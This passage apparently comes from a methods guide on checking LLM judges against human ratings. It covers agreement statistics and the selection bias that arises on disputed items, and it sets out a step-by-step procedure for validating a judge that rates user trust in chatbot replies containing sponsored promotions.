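Comparing judges with merged human ratings can also make them look better than people, as in the empathy studies. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed three software benchmarks. In one, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. GPT-4's agreement with the median of the six ratings was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the six people's agreement with one another was 0.69. But when each person was compared with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.78, slightly higher than GPT-4's. Three newer judges did worse than GPT-4 on this task, with 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

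Comparing a judge with human raters is especially misleading on the items the raters dispute most. On code summaries that people disagreed about, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median much better than people agreed with one another. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and classed summaries as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. The human's lead was even bigger than GPT-4-turbo's. Selecting items because certain raters disagree about them gives any outside rater an apparent advantage over those raters, so such a lead is no evidence of superhuman judgement.

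For cases that need a single number, He and colleagues propose a score that is 0 for random answers and 1 for human-level agreement. It gives disputed items less weight. In the notes benchmark, the most disputed half of the items got 17% of the weight. This weighting makes sense for code, where disagreement may be mostly noise. For felt manipulation, it would give less weight to the replies that some users resent and others don't, so an evaluator should also report results for those replies.

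### A test procedure for a trust judge

An evaluator who wants to use a judge to measure trust in sponsored replies could test it in the following order, writing down the pass marks before seeing any results.

1. Choose whose ratings count. Trust in one's own chatbot and annoyance at an interruption call for participant ratings. Reader ratings are enough for a question about how a reply looks to outsiders. Participants bring their expectations with them, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that these affected users' evaluations more than the model's performance did. Expectations are part of trust, so this is no reason to switch to readers, but everyone should get the same description of the chatbot. After the trust question, ask participants whether they noticed a promotion, then tell them about the sponsorship and ask about trust again.

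2. Collect repeat ratings on a random sample. With readers, have several people rate each reply independently, and keep every rating instead of a consensus. A conversation has only one participant, so ask that person to rate it again a few weeks later. Let raters say when two answers seem equally reasonable. Once the evaluator knows how noisy the ratings are, single ratings of more replies are the better buy for estimating an average.

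3. Estimate the human ceiling from the repeat ratings. Also compare each reader with the combined answer of the others, and compare the judge with the same combined answer. If the judge does about as well as a left-out reader, a better prompt may have little to add. If readers barely agree, the question needs work before the judge does.

4. Run order swaps and minimal-difference pairs. Reverse every paired comparison and record the swap error. Then take one recipe and change a single thing at a time: add the TansyBox sentence, label it, move it, or polish the prose around it. Check whether the judge's scores change in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount. The correlation between the two sets of differences also shows how many ratings the judge would save in later comparisons.

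5. Compare levels across judges. Score the same replies with at least two judges from different developers and correct both with the same human sample. Suppose the first has averages of 3.9 on the unrated replies and 3.8 on the rated ones, and the second has 2.6 and 2.5. Both corrected averages are 3.4, despite the gap of 1.3 points. If the corrected averages differ by more than the margin of error, the rated sample may not be representative, or one judge may be reacting to something that the other ignores.

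6. Check user groups. An average error of 0.5 points could consist of 0.2 points for the two thirds of users who have never heard of TansyBox and 1.1 points for the third who once struggled to cancel a subscription. The overall correction would be wrong for both groups. A group that supplies only 30 of the 200 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.36 points (again with a standard deviation of 1), so the evaluator should recruit extra people from any group that matters.

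7. Re-test after each model change. If only the judge changes, the old human ratings are still good, and the evaluator can run the new judge on the same replies at little cost. If the chatbot or the ad format changes, people have to rate new replies. A provider can also update a model without renaming it, as Maier and colleagues suspect happened with GPT-4o, so it is worth re-running the judge on the stored replies every month even when nobody has announced a change.
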